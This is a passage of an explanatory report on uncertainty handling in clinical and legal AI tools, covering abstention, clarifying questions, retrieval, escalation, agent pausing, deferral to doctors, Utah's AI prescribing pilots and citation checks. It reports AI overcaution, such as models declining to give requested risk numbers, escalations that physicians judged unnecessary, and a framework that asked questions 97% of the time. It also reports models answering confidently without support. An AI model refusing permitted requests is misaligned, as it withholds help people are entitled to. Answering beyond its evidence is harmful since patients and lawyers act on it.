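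Larger models were not consistently better at abstaining. Putting worked examples in the prompt or telling the model to reason step by step made almost no difference. Switching on the "thinking" mode of Qwen models raised accuracy slightly but made them abstain slightly less often. The experiments don't establish why, but a plausible explanation is that all these changes help a model reach an answer, whereas abstaining requires it to detect that the question doesn't support one. A long chain of reasoning can even make a model less likely to abstain, because the model may fill the gap with an assumption.

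Machcha and colleagues also asked annotators when abstention was medically appropriate. The annotators judged it appropriate for 77.55% of the shortened questions. The model abstained on only 13.16% of those, and 71.43% of its abstentions were appropriate. Abstaining at random would have been appropriate 77.55% of the time, although Machcha and colleagues interpret the 71.43% as showing that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily. The percentages fit a sample of 49 questions, in which the model abstained on 5 of the 38 where abstention was appropriate and 2 of the 11 where it wasn't. These counts are very small, but they don't suggest that the model could distinguish between the two groups.

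In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) removed the right answer from medical exam questions and added the option "I abstain". Models rarely chose it, even when the researchers hid the question. *Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical Versus Semantic Medical Knowledge* found no significant correlation between accuracy and how often models abstained. A developer who wants reliable abstention should therefore apply a tested threshold to a separate score instead of relying on the model to abstain.

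### When abstention does harm

A strict threshold can make the system abstain too often. *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* tested whether models would put numbers on the words doctors use for medical risks. The models often declined, although earlier research had found that patients prefer numbers. They declined more often when the question sounded anxious or the condition was severe, even though, according to the study, such patients are more likely to look for health information online.

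Some users will ask another tool when the system abstains. Suppose a health assistant would get 60 of its 400 hardest questions wrong, so it abstains on all 400. If every user then consults a doctor who answers correctly, abstention prevents 60 errors. But if 240 of them turn to a general chatbot that gets a quarter of these questions wrong, they receive 60 wrong answers and the benefit is gone. The developer can't see this in the system's logs because the users got those answers elsewhere.

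When the software declines to answer, it should tell the user what to do next, because delay can do as much damage as a wrong answer. A patient with chest pain who reads only "I can't answer this" may wait until morning, so the message should say to call an ambulance. A lawyer with a filing due tonight may go back to an unverified draft. *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, a study of answers to patients with diabetic kidney disease, concluded that generic disclaimers alone were unlikely to prevent harm from omissions in the answers, and recommended listing the symptoms that call for professional review.

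### Asking for what is missing

Abstention also wastes information. If the confidence score is low because the troponin result is missing, a bare refusal doesn't prompt the doctor to look it up or order the test. The software could instead ask for the result, which can remove the uncertainty.

The software first lists the possible answers, such as the diagnoses that fit the record. For each question it could ask, it estimates how much the reply would narrow the list. It asks the best question, adds the reply to the record, and computes a new score. It stops when the score passes the threshold or when no remaining question is worth the user's time.

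A common way to compare questions is *expected information gain*. Let $H(D)$ be the entropy over the possible diagnoses $D$, the same measure of spread as in semantic entropy. The gain from question $q$ is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the reply $a$:

$$\text{gain}(q) = H(D) - \sum_a \Pr(a)\,H(D \mid a).$$

Suppose a patient with chest pain has a 10% chance of a heart attack, and a troponin test is positive in 90% of patients who are having one and 10% of those who aren't. A positive result would raise the chance to 50%, and a negative one would lower it to about 1%. On average, the test would reduce the entropy from 0.33 to 0.18, a gain of 0.15. If the software asked about recent stress instead, and 60% of patients with a heart attack and 50% of the others would say yes, the gain would be only 0.002.

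Information gain doesn't reflect what is at stake, so a developer may prefer to measure whether the reply would change the decision. Suppose missing a heart attack counts as a loss of 100 units and an unnecessary admission as a loss of 5. Without more information, the doctor should admit the patient, because the expected loss is 4.5 units, compared with 10 for sending him home. With the troponin result, the doctor admits him if it is positive and discharges him if it is negative, and the expected loss falls to 1.45. The test is worth up to about 3 units of cost and delay. The question about stress is worth nothing, because the doctor should admit the patient whatever the answer is.

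According to *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026), a medical research system called MedClarify keeps a list of candidate diagnoses and asks the follow-up question with the highest expected information gain. Another system, MAI-DxO, has the model play several roles, including one that challenges the leading diagnosis and one that controls the cost of tests. *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (2025) uses information gain to choose tests. The clinician can review the model's simulated test outcomes, override the recommendation, and enter a different test result. The method treats each disease as a separate yes-or-no decision, so it doesn't weigh several diagnoses against one another.

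These methods can fail if the model settles on one diagnosis too early. If it assigns nearly all the probability to indigestion, for example, further questions are expected to add little information, and the software stops asking. This is a realistic worry because, in a test of 21 models on 29 clinical vignettes, the models were often much better at naming the final diagnosis than at keeping a broad list of possible diagnoses open (Managed Healthcare Executive, *Overcoming the overconfidence problem*, 2026).

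Badly worded questions also cause failures. *ALFA* (2025) trains models to ask clinical questions that are clear, targeted, answerable, relevant to the diagnosis and free of leading wording. A leading question such as "The pain isn't spreading to your arm, is it?" invites the patient to say no.

*An Engineering Framework for Curiosity Driven and Humble AI in Clinical Decision Support* (Cajas Ordoñez, Celi and colleagues, 2026) describes BODHI, the framework with the largest reported effect on how often models ask for more context. Before answering, the model has to assess its confidence and identify what it doesn't know. Rules then determine whether it should answer, hedge, ask or recommend a human expert. The team tested two small models on 200 difficult vignettes. With BODHI, GPT-4.1-mini's rate of asking for more context rose from 7.8% to 97.3%, according to The Brighter Side of News'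 *MIT researchers look to create a more 'humble' AI*. GPT-4o-mini went from never asking to asking in 735 of 1,000 runs, The Korea Times (2026) reported.

These rates show that a framework can change a model's behaviour without retraining it, but they don't show that the questions were needed. A model that asks 97% of the time barely distinguishes between cases, and an emergency doctor would soon tire of the questions. The paper's overall quality score rose by 16.6 percentage points for GPT-4.1-mini but by only 2.2 for GPT-4o-mini, so a large increase in questions doesn't guarantee much better responses. BODHI's developers have tested it only on vignettes, as Managed Healthcare Executive notes, and plan to try it in clinical workflows next.

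A fixed rule can be more selective. The kidney disease study recommends that the software ask for clinical context when patients ask about medication, laboratory changes, fluid intake, diet or referral. If the context isn't available, the software should give cautious advice. In the citation case, a similar rule could require the software to ask which state's law applies before it searches. Neither rule needs a confidence score, but scores are more useful for gaps nobody anticipated.

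### Retrieving documents and running tools

If a document could resolve the doubt, the software can look for it without interrupting the user. Some systems decide whether to search as they write. In FLARE, a method that Lin and colleagues review, the model drafts its next sentence and the software checks the probability of each token. If any falls below a threshold, the software turns the draft into a search query and rewrites the sentence using the results. Because it checks tokens individually, one doubtful drug name can trigger a search even when the sentence's average probability is high.

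The Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent (UALA), described by Lin and colleagues, uses tools only when the model's confidence is low. The model first answers directly, and the software measures the model's confidence in that answer. If the confidence is above a threshold set on a small number of past cases, the software returns the answer. Otherwise, it searches or runs other tools. This reduces tool calls and avoids introducing irrelevant search results when the model can already answer the question.

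UALA's rule fits legal research poorly. A lawyer has to verify every citation, so the software needs to fetch the judgment even if the model's confidence is 99%. The rule also misses outdated knowledge, since a model can be highly confident of a standard that is no longer in force. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, observe that models trained on text from before South Korea's 2022 reform of its fire-safety codes often give the old standards. For questions that depend on current law or clinical guidelines, it's safer to retrieve every time.

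The right response depends on how retrieval failed. If the search returns nothing useful, the software can try another query. If two sources disagree, more searching may only add sources without resolving the disagreement, and the software should show the conflicting passages side by side or pass them to a person. Standard uncertainty scores don't always rise when the retrieved text contradicts the answer, so the software needs a separate check for conflict.

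Some systems combine retrieval with abstention. Lin and colleagues describe one that answers directly if the estimated risk is low, retrieves documents if it isn't, and abstains if the risk is still too high after retrieval. The developer has to set the two thresholds together because the retrieval stage receives only the questions that the first stage rejected. A threshold tested on a normal mix of questions would let too many errors through at that stage.

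Statutes make retrieval harder because a rule and the definitions it depends on can be in different documents. Korean fire-safety law, for example, has special requirements for a "windowless floor", a floor whose openings add up to no more than one-thirtieth of its area. The rules for calculating the area are in a decree under the Building Act. A search for "windowless floor" finds the fire-safety law easily but can miss the decree, which doesn't use the phrase.

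Chae and colleagues tested document search on 876 questions that the public had put to the Korean fire agency. The best method found about 75% of the relevant documents in its top 50 results, so legal software will often work from an incomplete set of sources. This method followed explicit citations from the documents it had already found, which raised the share of relevant documents in the top ten from 49% to 53% for one search model and from 54% to 55% for another.

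To test what models do then, Chae and colleagues used GPT-4o to write 3,395 multiple-choice questions that each require two linked documents to answer. A model given both documents should answer, and abstaining counts as a failure, while a model given only one should choose "Cannot be determined with the given information".

| Model | Correctly abstained with one document | Correctly answered with both |
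|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.1% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.4% | 86.1% |
| Exaone3.5-7.8B | 52.3% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.3% | 79.5% |
| HyperClovaX-14B | 43.0% | 84.5% |

A system that always abstained would score 100% in the middle column and 0% in the last, so the two figures have to be read together. Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o look equally good with complete sources, but Qwen3-32B answered far more often when it should have abstained. Further training on legal text made both Qwen models more accurate with complete sources but worse at abstaining with incomplete ones. A law firm that compared products only on questions with complete sources could easily pick the one that more often answers when it should abstain.

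The failures may be less alarming than they look. The models answered 56 to 67% of the questions correctly with no documents, so some of their answers with one document were probably right, from memory. The benchmark still counts those answers as failures, which is reasonable for legal work because a lawyer can't cite a model's memory. All five models are also now dated, and the questions were synthetic.

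### Calling a stronger model

A stronger model can help when the record is complete but the case is difficult. A cheap model answers every case first, and the software sends the answers with low confidence scores to the stronger, more expensive model, as in *ReDAct*.

Suppose the small model costs 1 cent per question and gets 100 of 1,000 wrong, while the large one costs 20 cents and gets 50 wrong. The software escalates the 300 lowest-scoring questions, which include 70 of the small model's errors. The large model gets 30 of these 300 wrong. Together they make 60 errors, 30 among the escalated questions and 30 that the small model made with high confidence, at an average cost of 7 cents per question. The combination is nearly as accurate as using the large model for every question and costs about a third as much.

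Even a perfect large model would not fix the 30 confident errors, since it never receives those questions. Further improvements to the large model therefore help less and less, and improving the small model's score may help more. A decision model can be a poor choice of small model if it has to decide for itself when to escalate, since Jev rarely escalated when it was wrong.

Escalating to a stronger model also doesn't help when information is missing. The stronger model can't work out a missing troponin result, and it may argue more persuasively for discharge without it. The software should therefore check for missing fields before it escalates.

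### Stopping before an irreversible step

An *agent* is a system in which a language model plans a task and carries it out through actions such as searching a record, drafting an order and sending it. Most of these actions are easy to undo, and the software can hold the others until a person approves them.

The trigger for pausing should depend on the harm an error would do as well as the confidence score. Under the earlier rule for weighing errors against deferrals, if a pause counts as 1 unit of harm and a mistake in a saved draft counts as 2, the confidence threshold for acting alone is 0.5. If a wrong discharge order counts as 100, the threshold is 0.99. The same agent can therefore write drafts freely and still need approval for nearly every order.

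KnowNo, a planning method for robots, replaces the single threshold with a conformal shortlist of actions. The robot proceeds if the shortlist contains one action and asks for help if it contains several. A clinical agent could do the same with possible orders, but the conformal guarantee relies on new cases resembling past ones. That assumption is harder to justify when each action depends on the ones before it.

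Lin and colleagues argue that an estimate of risk isn't enough to choose the response, because what matters is whether intervening would improve the outcome. They call this difference the *intervention advantage*. For an intervention $i$, such as pausing or undoing a step, and the history $h_t$ up to step $t$,

$$A_i(h_t) = \mathbb{E}[U \mid h_t, \text{intervene}] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid h_t, \text{continue}],$$

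where $U$ measures how well the task turns out. Suppose that there is a 30% chance that an agent has written the wrong dose. If the prescription is still a draft, a pause lets a doctor correct it. If the agent has already sent it, pausing the agent achieves little, and someone needs to call the pharmacy. The risk is the same, but the useful response is different. The formula is hard to apply in practice, since the developer has to predict both outcomes, and Lin and colleagues note that the field has no standard way to estimate them.

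A simpler approach is to list the irreversible actions in advance and block them all, but this fails when the list is incomplete. The list might omit sending email, for example, because it looks harmless. But if a legal agent emails opposing counsel a file that contains confidential advice, the firm may not be able to undo the damage. It's safer to list the actions the agent may take alone and block everything else.

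### How errors build up over many steps

An agent that is usually right at each step can still fail often. If each of 20 steps succeeds 98% of the time, the steps are independent, and no later step repairs an earlier mistake, the chance that all of them succeed is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 67\%.$$

To get that chance up to 95%, each step would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time.

Steps in a real task are rarely independent, because each one builds on earlier ones. If a clinical agent reads the wrong patient's record at the start, most of its later steps will probably be wrong too. For a given error rate per step, fewer runs fail when errors cluster in the same runs. If each of 20 steps succeeds 98% of the time, the share of runs that succeed can be anywhere from 60%, if no two errors fall in the same run, to 98%, if all 20 steps fail together.

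Good calibration at each step therefore doesn't guarantee a good estimate for the whole task. Lin and colleagues show this with two steps that each succeed half the time and are correctly assigned 50% confidence. Multiplying the two confidences gives a 25% chance that both steps succeed. But if both succeed whenever the same coin lands heads, the true chance is 50%, and if one needs heads and the other tails, it is zero.

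*Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation*, by Zhang, Yue and He (2026), gives clinical examples from a system in which several agents interpret heart ultrasounds. One agent may leave out an important finding when it summarises the patient for the next. A general triage agent may treat a heart rate of 140 as an emergency, while a paediatric agent treats it as normal for a newborn. If blood flow measurements are missing, the system may have to ask a person for clarification before moving on to a plan. Asking then is much better than noticing the gap in the final report, after other agents have relied on the incomplete data.

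SAUP, a method that Zhao and colleagues published in 2025, combines the uncertainties of an agent's steps into one figure for the whole run, giving more weight to the steps that matter more in context. A weighted average illustrates the idea. If three steps have uncertainties of 0.05, 0.40 and 0.05, their plain average is 0.17. If the doubtful step reads the troponin result and gets 80% of the weight, with 10% for each of the others, the average rises to 0.33. If that step only formats the letter and gets 10%, while one of the others gets 80%, the average falls to 0.085. Weighting can't help with a confident mistake. If the agent misreads the troponin result with an uncertainty of 0.05, that step adds at most 0.05 to the average, whatever its weight.

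Agents' own estimates of whether they will succeed aren't very informative either. Lin and colleagues tested four models in three experiments, with tasks of up to 50 steps. They compared the agents' stated confidence at several checkpoints with the share of runs that eventually succeeded. The stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. The step number can be informative because runs still going at step 40 may be more likely to fail than runs at step 5. A developer should check whether an agent's confidence score predicts success better than the step number before relying on it.

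In the experiments, agents were also overconfident late in long runs, but pooling all the checkpoints hid this. Suppose an agent states 70% confidence equally often at step 5 and step 40. If 80% of those runs succeed at step 5 but only 60% at step 40, the pooled success rate is 70%, and the agent looks perfectly calibrated. The late estimates matter most if the agent files the brief or sends the order at the end.

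None of these studies took place in a clinic or law firm. UALA and SAUP come from research on general question answering, and the clinical tests of abstaining and asking questions used exam items and written vignettes. Before using an agent, a hospital or firm can run it on closed cases with its outside actions switched off. Experts would then record whether each run succeeded, and the developer could calculate calibration separately for each checkpoint, especially the last one before an irreversible step.

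## Handing uncertain cases to clinicians

Running an agent on closed cases can also show how much work it would leave for doctors. Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026), in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, tried this with a diagnostic agent and 551 emergency cases from a Boston hospital. The agent kept a case if repeated runs gave much the same diagnosis, and otherwise deferred it to a doctor. No doctors worked through the deferred cases, so the study measures how well the software sorts patients but not how well doctors would handle the cases it defers.

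### Five consultations for each patient

The agent runs on an institution's own computers, so patient records aren't sent to outside companies. The main tests used the open model GLM-4.5-Air. Another model played the patient and answered the agent's questions from the real history. The agent also requested examination findings, laboratory results and written radiology reports, and had at most ten turns to reach a single diagnosis. Every patient had one of seven conditions, such as appendicitis, pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung. The agent's diagnosis matched the hospital's label in 499 cases (90.6%).

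The software repeated the whole consultation five times per patient. To compare the free-text diagnoses, it used a small language model to turn each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and averaged the similarity of these lists over the ten possible pairs of runs. A score of 0.90 therefore doesn't mean that 90% of the runs agreed. If four runs give identical diagnoses and the fifth has a similarity of $s$ to them, the score is

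$$\frac{6 \times 1 + 4 \times s}{10},$$

which falls below 0.90 whenever $s$ is below 0.75. One dissenting run can be enough to defer a patient. So can one run that words the same diagnosis very differently, which may explain some of the unnecessary deferrals.

Five runs can still differ even though the researchers set the model to pick its most probable token almost every time. A small difference early in a conversation can lead the agent to order another test and reach a different conclusion.

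Consistency of the diagnosis had an AUROC of 0.860, compared with 0.747 for token probability. It was also the best of the diagnosis scores in three other open models. Counting hedges such as "possible" in the agent's written reasoning did fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.792. The density of medical terms in that reasoning had an AUROC of 0.426, slightly worse than chance, so heavy use of medical terms is not a reason to trust a diagnosis.

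With a consistency threshold of 0.90, the cases divided as follows:

| | Diagnosis right | Diagnosis wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the agent | 269 | 3 | 272 |
| Deferred to a doctor | 230 | 49 | 279 |
| All cases | 499 | 52 | 551 |

Filtering by consistency kept 49.4% of cases, and 98.9% of the kept diagnoses were right. Filtering by token probability, even with a threshold of 0.98, kept only 22.5% of cases, and 97.6% of those diagnoses were right, or about three errors in 124 cases. Consistency therefore let the agent keep more than twice as many patients with the same number of errors.

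### Withheld histories and harder cases

In another test, Zhang and colleagues removed the complaint and medical history from the instructions of the model playing the patient, so that model made up symptoms. The agent could still request real test results, but its accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%. Consistency also fell sharply, but it still separated right from wrong diagnoses well, with an AUROC of 0.875. Token probability and the hedging score changed much less. For pneumonia, both rose and stayed above 0.90 while accuracy declined.

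This is good evidence for using consistency rather than token probability, but the test differs somewhat from a case with a missing troponin result. The model playing the patient had no facts to work from, so the five runs presumably produced diagnoses based on somewhat different histories. A laboratory result missing from the record is missing in every run, and all five runs can make the same assumption about it. More encouragingly, in one case that physicians reviewed, a patient with a urinary tract infection had no urine test on file, and the agent's diagnoses varied between runs.

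Results were weaker on VivaBench, a set of 990 cases that physicians compiled from published case reports in ten specialty groups. The agent, running on Qwen-3.5, got 72.2% right under a lenient rule that also accepted plausible alternative diagnoses. The AUROC for consistency was 0.719. At the most accurate setting, a threshold of 0.85, the agent's diagnosis was kept in 32.0% of cases, and 89.9% of those diagnoses were right. About one kept diagnosis in ten was therefore wrong, compared with one in 90 on the emergency cases. Case reports tend to describe unusual patients, so VivaBench is probably harder than ordinary practice, but hospitals also see unusual patients and can't always identify them in advance.

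The threshold's effect also depends on parts of the software that don't seem clinical. Replacing the small model that compares diagnoses raised coverage from 62.6% to 73.9% at a threshold of 0.85, without making the kept diagnoses more accurate. A hospital that used the study's 0.90 threshold in its own system could get a very different error rate.

Running the consultation five times uses about five times as many tokens as running it once. With three runs, the agent kept 51.7% of the emergency cases and made seven errors. With ten runs, it kept 46.3% and made one error. Going from five runs to ten doubled the computation, removed two errors and sent about 17 more patients to doctors. These counts are small, so the difference may be partly luck.

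### What the queue means for staff

Of the 279 deferred diagnoses, 230 were already correct, so reviewers would see nearly five correct diagnoses for every wrong one. If they caught 70% of the 49 errors and left the correct diagnoses alone, about 15 errors would remain among the deferred cases. With the three errors among the kept cases, the total would be about 18 in 551 patients, compared with 52 without review. Reviewing all 551 cases at the same catch rate would leave about 16 errors. Checking the 272 kept cases would therefore nearly double the work to prevent about two more errors, which is the main argument for selective autonomy.

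But reviewers can also change a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. Doing so in 5% of the 230 correct cases would add about 12 errors, for a total of 29. At 15%, they would add as many errors as they removed. The catch rate matters just as much, and it may fall if reviewers get used to approving what they see, a form of automation bias discussed in a later section. If it fell from 70% to 40%, about 32 errors would remain, even if reviewers introduced none. That increase of roughly 15 is far larger than the two errors that five extra runs removed, so a hospital might do better to spend money on reviewers' time than on more computation.

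If each review takes six minutes, reviewing the whole queue takes 28 hours, or about 49 minutes for every error caught at the 70% rate. That may be a good use of a doctor's time when the error is a missed clot in the lung. It's also much less time than diagnosing every patient from scratch, as doctors do now. But the study didn't compare the agent with ordinary care, so nobody knows whether the hospital's doctors would make more or fewer than 18 errors without it.

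Zhang and colleagues let the agent consult MedGemma, a medical model, as a critic that challenged its diagnosis before the agent finalized it. The critic didn't improve overall accuracy, which was 87.1% with it and 88.4% without it.

Three errors in 272 cases are compatible with a true error rate as high as nearly 3%, by the kind of calculation used earlier to certify an error rate. In a hospital that sees 10,000 such patients a year, the agent would give about 55 wrong diagnoses without review at the observed rate, and about 140 at the upper limit. That limit holds only for similar patients and a threshold fixed in advance.

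Older patients may do worse under such a system. On both sets of cases drawn from hospital records, the agent was less accurate for older age groups than for younger adults, while differences between the sexes were smaller. The cause could be more complicated illness, the way doctors document older patients, or bias in the model. If consistency falls along with accuracy, the software will defer more older patients to doctors, and they'll wait longer. If consistency doesn't fall enough, more of them will get a wrong diagnosis that no doctor reviews. An operator can find out which is happening by reporting coverage and the accepted-case error rate for each age group.

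### Errors that five runs share

Physicians reviewed some of the confident errors, those on which the runs agreed, and found that not all were mistakes. In one emergency case, the agent repeatedly diagnosed epiploic appendagitis, an inflammation of small fatty pouches on the bowel, matching the radiology report. The hospital's coding system had no code for it, so the record listed diverticulitis instead. In another case, the label was an inflamed gallbladder and the agent chose pancreatitis, which the full record listed as a secondary diagnosis. The three errors among the kept cases may therefore overstate the harm, although treating only the pancreatitis would leave the patient's gallbladder inflamed.

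Physicians also reviewed ten high-consistency errors from VivaBench. In several, the agent named the condition that a doctor would reasonably act on first, and the official answer depended on later tests. For example, it diagnosed a heart attack in a patient who turned out to have Takotsubo syndrome, a heart condition that often follows severe stress and can look like a heart attack when the patient arrives. Treating such a patient for a possible heart attack is normal early care.

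Other errors were real. The agent attributed one patient's high calcium to multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, when the cause was an overactive parathyroid gland. It settled on a familiar explanation and gave too little weight to findings that suggested another cause. In another case, it diagnosed a form of paralysis linked to thyroid disease, but the patient had secretly taken a drug that caused the symptoms. A human doctor could easily have missed this too, but might have noticed something in the patient's manner, which a text-based agent can't observe.

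The random checks of accepted cases described earlier would eventually catch some of these errors. When one finding decides between two diagnoses, a fixed rule could also require the agent to obtain that finding before it keeps the case.

### Giving the reviewer a tentative finding

When software passes a case to a doctor, it can send the record alone or add the model's tentative finding and reasons. The second approach is called *guided deferral*. Strong, Men and Noble (2024), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, built such a system to read reports of spinal scans and decide whether a particular kind of narrowing was present at each level of the lower spine.

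The software works in three steps:

1. A small language model writes its best reason for the finding, its best reason against, a conclusion and a probability.
2. A classifier that reads the model's internal state gives another probability $p$, and the software computes the confidence as $2\,|p - 0.5|$. A probability of 0.60 gives a confidence of 0.20, and a probability of 0.05 gives 0.90.
3. The software handles the confident cases itself and sends the others to a person together with the model's text.

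In one example, the model's output gave a finding a 60% probability, with one reason for it and one against. The reason for it was that the report described a narrowed nerve opening compressing the nerve, and the reason against was that the report never named the condition. A reviewer can check both reasons against the report within seconds, but couldn't do that with the probability alone.

In a pilot, 20 researchers with biomedical backgrounds, none of them spine specialists, each judged the 30 cases about which the model was least certain. They first saw examples of the model's output and its past performance. When a participant's answer differed from the model's, they saw guidance and could keep or change their answer; otherwise, they moved on to the next case. Every participant was more accurate after seeing guidance, and their average accuracy was higher than the model's. They were also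 more likely to change their answer when the model was right than when it was wrong.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the written reasons made the difference. Each question had only two possible answers, so participants could tell that the model disagreed with them simply because guidance appeared. They might have improved just as much from hearing "the model disagrees, look again", but the pilot had no group that received only this message. The pilot also showed no guidance to participants who agreed with the model, so the guidance couldn't correct mistakes they shared with the model.

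Participants also committed to an answer before they learned the model's, which probably helped. In a busy hospital queue, the doctor would more likely see the tentative finding first, which creates a risk of *anchoring*, in which a person stays too close to the first answer they see. Strong and colleagues warn of this risk and recommend training clinicians about it.

How much anchoring matters depends on how often the model is right in the cases it defers. The diagnostic agent deferred 279 cases, and was right in 230 of them and wrong in 49. Suppose a doctor working alone would get 15% of each group wrong, and that seeing the agent's diagnosis lowers this error rate to 5% when the agent is right but raises it to 50% when the agent is wrong. The doctor's total errors would then fall from about 42 to 36, but errors in the cases where the agent was wrong would rise from about seven to 25.

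Suppose a better score defers fewer correct diagnoses, so that the agent is wrong on half of another 279-case queue. At the same error rates, the doctor would make about 77 errors after seeing the agent's diagnoses and 42 without seeing them. Showing reviewers the system's diagnoses therefore becomes riskier as the system gets better at deferring only its mistakes. These error rates are invented, but the pattern holds whenever a wrong suggestion reduces the doctor's accuracy more than a correct one improves it.

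It therefore seems best for the doctor to record a diagnosis before seeing the software's, at least for decisions that could do serious harm. This takes extra time on every case, but the software can save some of it by giving the doctor the facts it has gathered and its reason for deferring. For the man with chest pain, it can show "troponin result missing" immediately and withhold "probably safe to discharge" until the doctor has recorded a diagnosis.

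### Live services in Utah

A Utah programme lets the state waive certain rules for companies testing AI, and several companies use the programme to prescribe medicines to real patients. The best-known pilot, which Doctronic launched in January 2026, charges $4 to renew an existing prescription for any of about 190 medicines. A chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about their health and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription, according to KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*. If it finds no problem, it can send the renewal to a pharmacy.

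Doctronic's published rules for referring a request to a physician are based on features of the case. In a letter to the state's medical licensing board, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) said that the system must pass requests to a physician if they fall outside established guidelines, are clinically complex or involve conflicting information. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. Medical Economics (2026) lists worrying symptoms and possible drug interactions as further triggers. The system may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or handle controlled drugs.

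Physicians check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes out and the next 1,000 afterwards. The system then works alone except when its rules require a person. In April the licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reported that the state refused, partly because a physician was still reviewing every decision. That reason will no longer apply once the reviews stop.

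TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises the results the state has released for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They agreed with 69% of the escalations and considered the other 31% overcautious.

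For every 1,000 requests, this means about 193 justified escalations and 65 cases where the system recommended renewal but the physician wanted more information. If the system should have escalated all 258, it escalated about 75% of them. The 91% agreement figure obscures this because most renewals are routine and any system would get them right. The estimate also depends on reviewers who worked from information the AI had gathered, so they may have missed problems the chatbot never asked about.

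Doctronic later reported to the state that it had 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), which relays an investigation that KUER published in October. That share is far below the 72% recommended for renewal, so the two figures probably measure different things. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the results for the state.

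Doctronic itself reports more favourable results, with 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. It has also told regulators that its treatment plans matched physicians' in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* attributes that figure to the company's own review. Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) reports that the top diagnosis matched in only 81% of cases, in what appears to be the same study. Urgent care is a different task from renewing a blood pressure drug, and a match rate doesn't measure whether the system escalates the right patients.

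Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, who identify a more basic weakness: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The researchers found nothing in the public materials showing that Doctronic's system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. Yet its drug list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug that requires blood tests for safe use. Medical Economics had reported at the launch that the pilot excludes drugs requiring regular laboratory monitoring. A rule that checks for an empty field can detect a missing troponin result only if the software has access to that field.

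The pilot also raises a question about the limits of device regulation. Under the FDA guidance discussed earlier, software that advises patients or acts without a professional's review would seem to count as a device. The agency declined to comment on Doctronic and said the issue was outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions under a similar agreement, has more specific triggers. The Utah Department of Commerce lists suicidality, severe side effects, signs of mania, pregnancy and a patient's request for a human. Each sends the patient to a clinician, however confident the model is. Such triggers suit dangers that are rare and known in advance, but they won't help with a patient who hides suicidal thoughts or describes them in words the software doesn't recognise.

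Nolla Health's app comes closest to deferring cases based on the AI's confidence. Since October 2026, it has prescribed acne creams and gels based on a face scan and a questionnaire, and it refers patients to a physician when the AI isn't confident enough, according to KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*. Nolla says its system agreed with doctors in more than 96% of internal test cases, NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports. To judge how well the referral rule works, outsiders would also need to know the share of cases the AI handles without referral and its error rate on those cases.

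Physicians review Nolla's prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and those for the next 400 afterwards. After that, they check at least 10% of prescriptions once a month, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). If the app writes 300 prescriptions a month and 2% are wrong, a random 10% sample has about a 45% chance of including any of the six errors. That may be tolerable for acne creams, whose usual side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The same rate would be hard to defend for heart medicines, so a company that moves on to riskier drugs would need to check a larger share.

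## Checking citations and reviewing documents in law

US courts expect a lawyer to verify every citation before filing, so a law firm can't check only a random 10% of them, as Nolla's doctors do with prescriptions. Software can still point to the citations most likely to be wrong and make each one quicker to read. In document review, lawyers have used scores, cut-offs and random samples for over a decade to sort large collections and find the documents the other side is entitled to see.

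### Existence and support

A citation check has to establish that the authority exists and that it supports the proposition.

Checking that a cited case exists is mostly a matter of lookup. A US case citation gives the parties' names, the volume and first page of the printed report, the court and the year, and software can compare these with a database. Checking that the case supports the claim usually requires reading it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), a position paper, argues that an authority has to support the proposition for the relevant jurisdiction, date, court and stage of the proceedings. In the hypothetical citation example, the judgment is real, but a paragraph that records counsel's argument doesn't establish that a tenant may withhold rent. A genuine holding from another state might persuade the court but wouldn't bind it.

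Retrieval mostly helps ensure that cited documents exist. If the software links only to documents in its database, every link leads to a real document. A *citator*, a service that lists later decisions citing a case and flags any that overruled it, helps check whether the case is still good law. Neither establishes what the case decided. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Lexis+ AI, the assistant of the legal database LexisNexis. The assistant presented an abortion-law standard as current although the US Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022. The linked case was real and no court had overturned it, but it described the old standard. A citator check on that case alone would probably not have flagged the problem.

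Real authorities are often cited in court for propositions they don't support. Damien Charlotin's database of court matters involving hallucinated material had 2,203 entries by October 2026, and Demir reports that 933 of them involved this error.

### Tests of legal research tools

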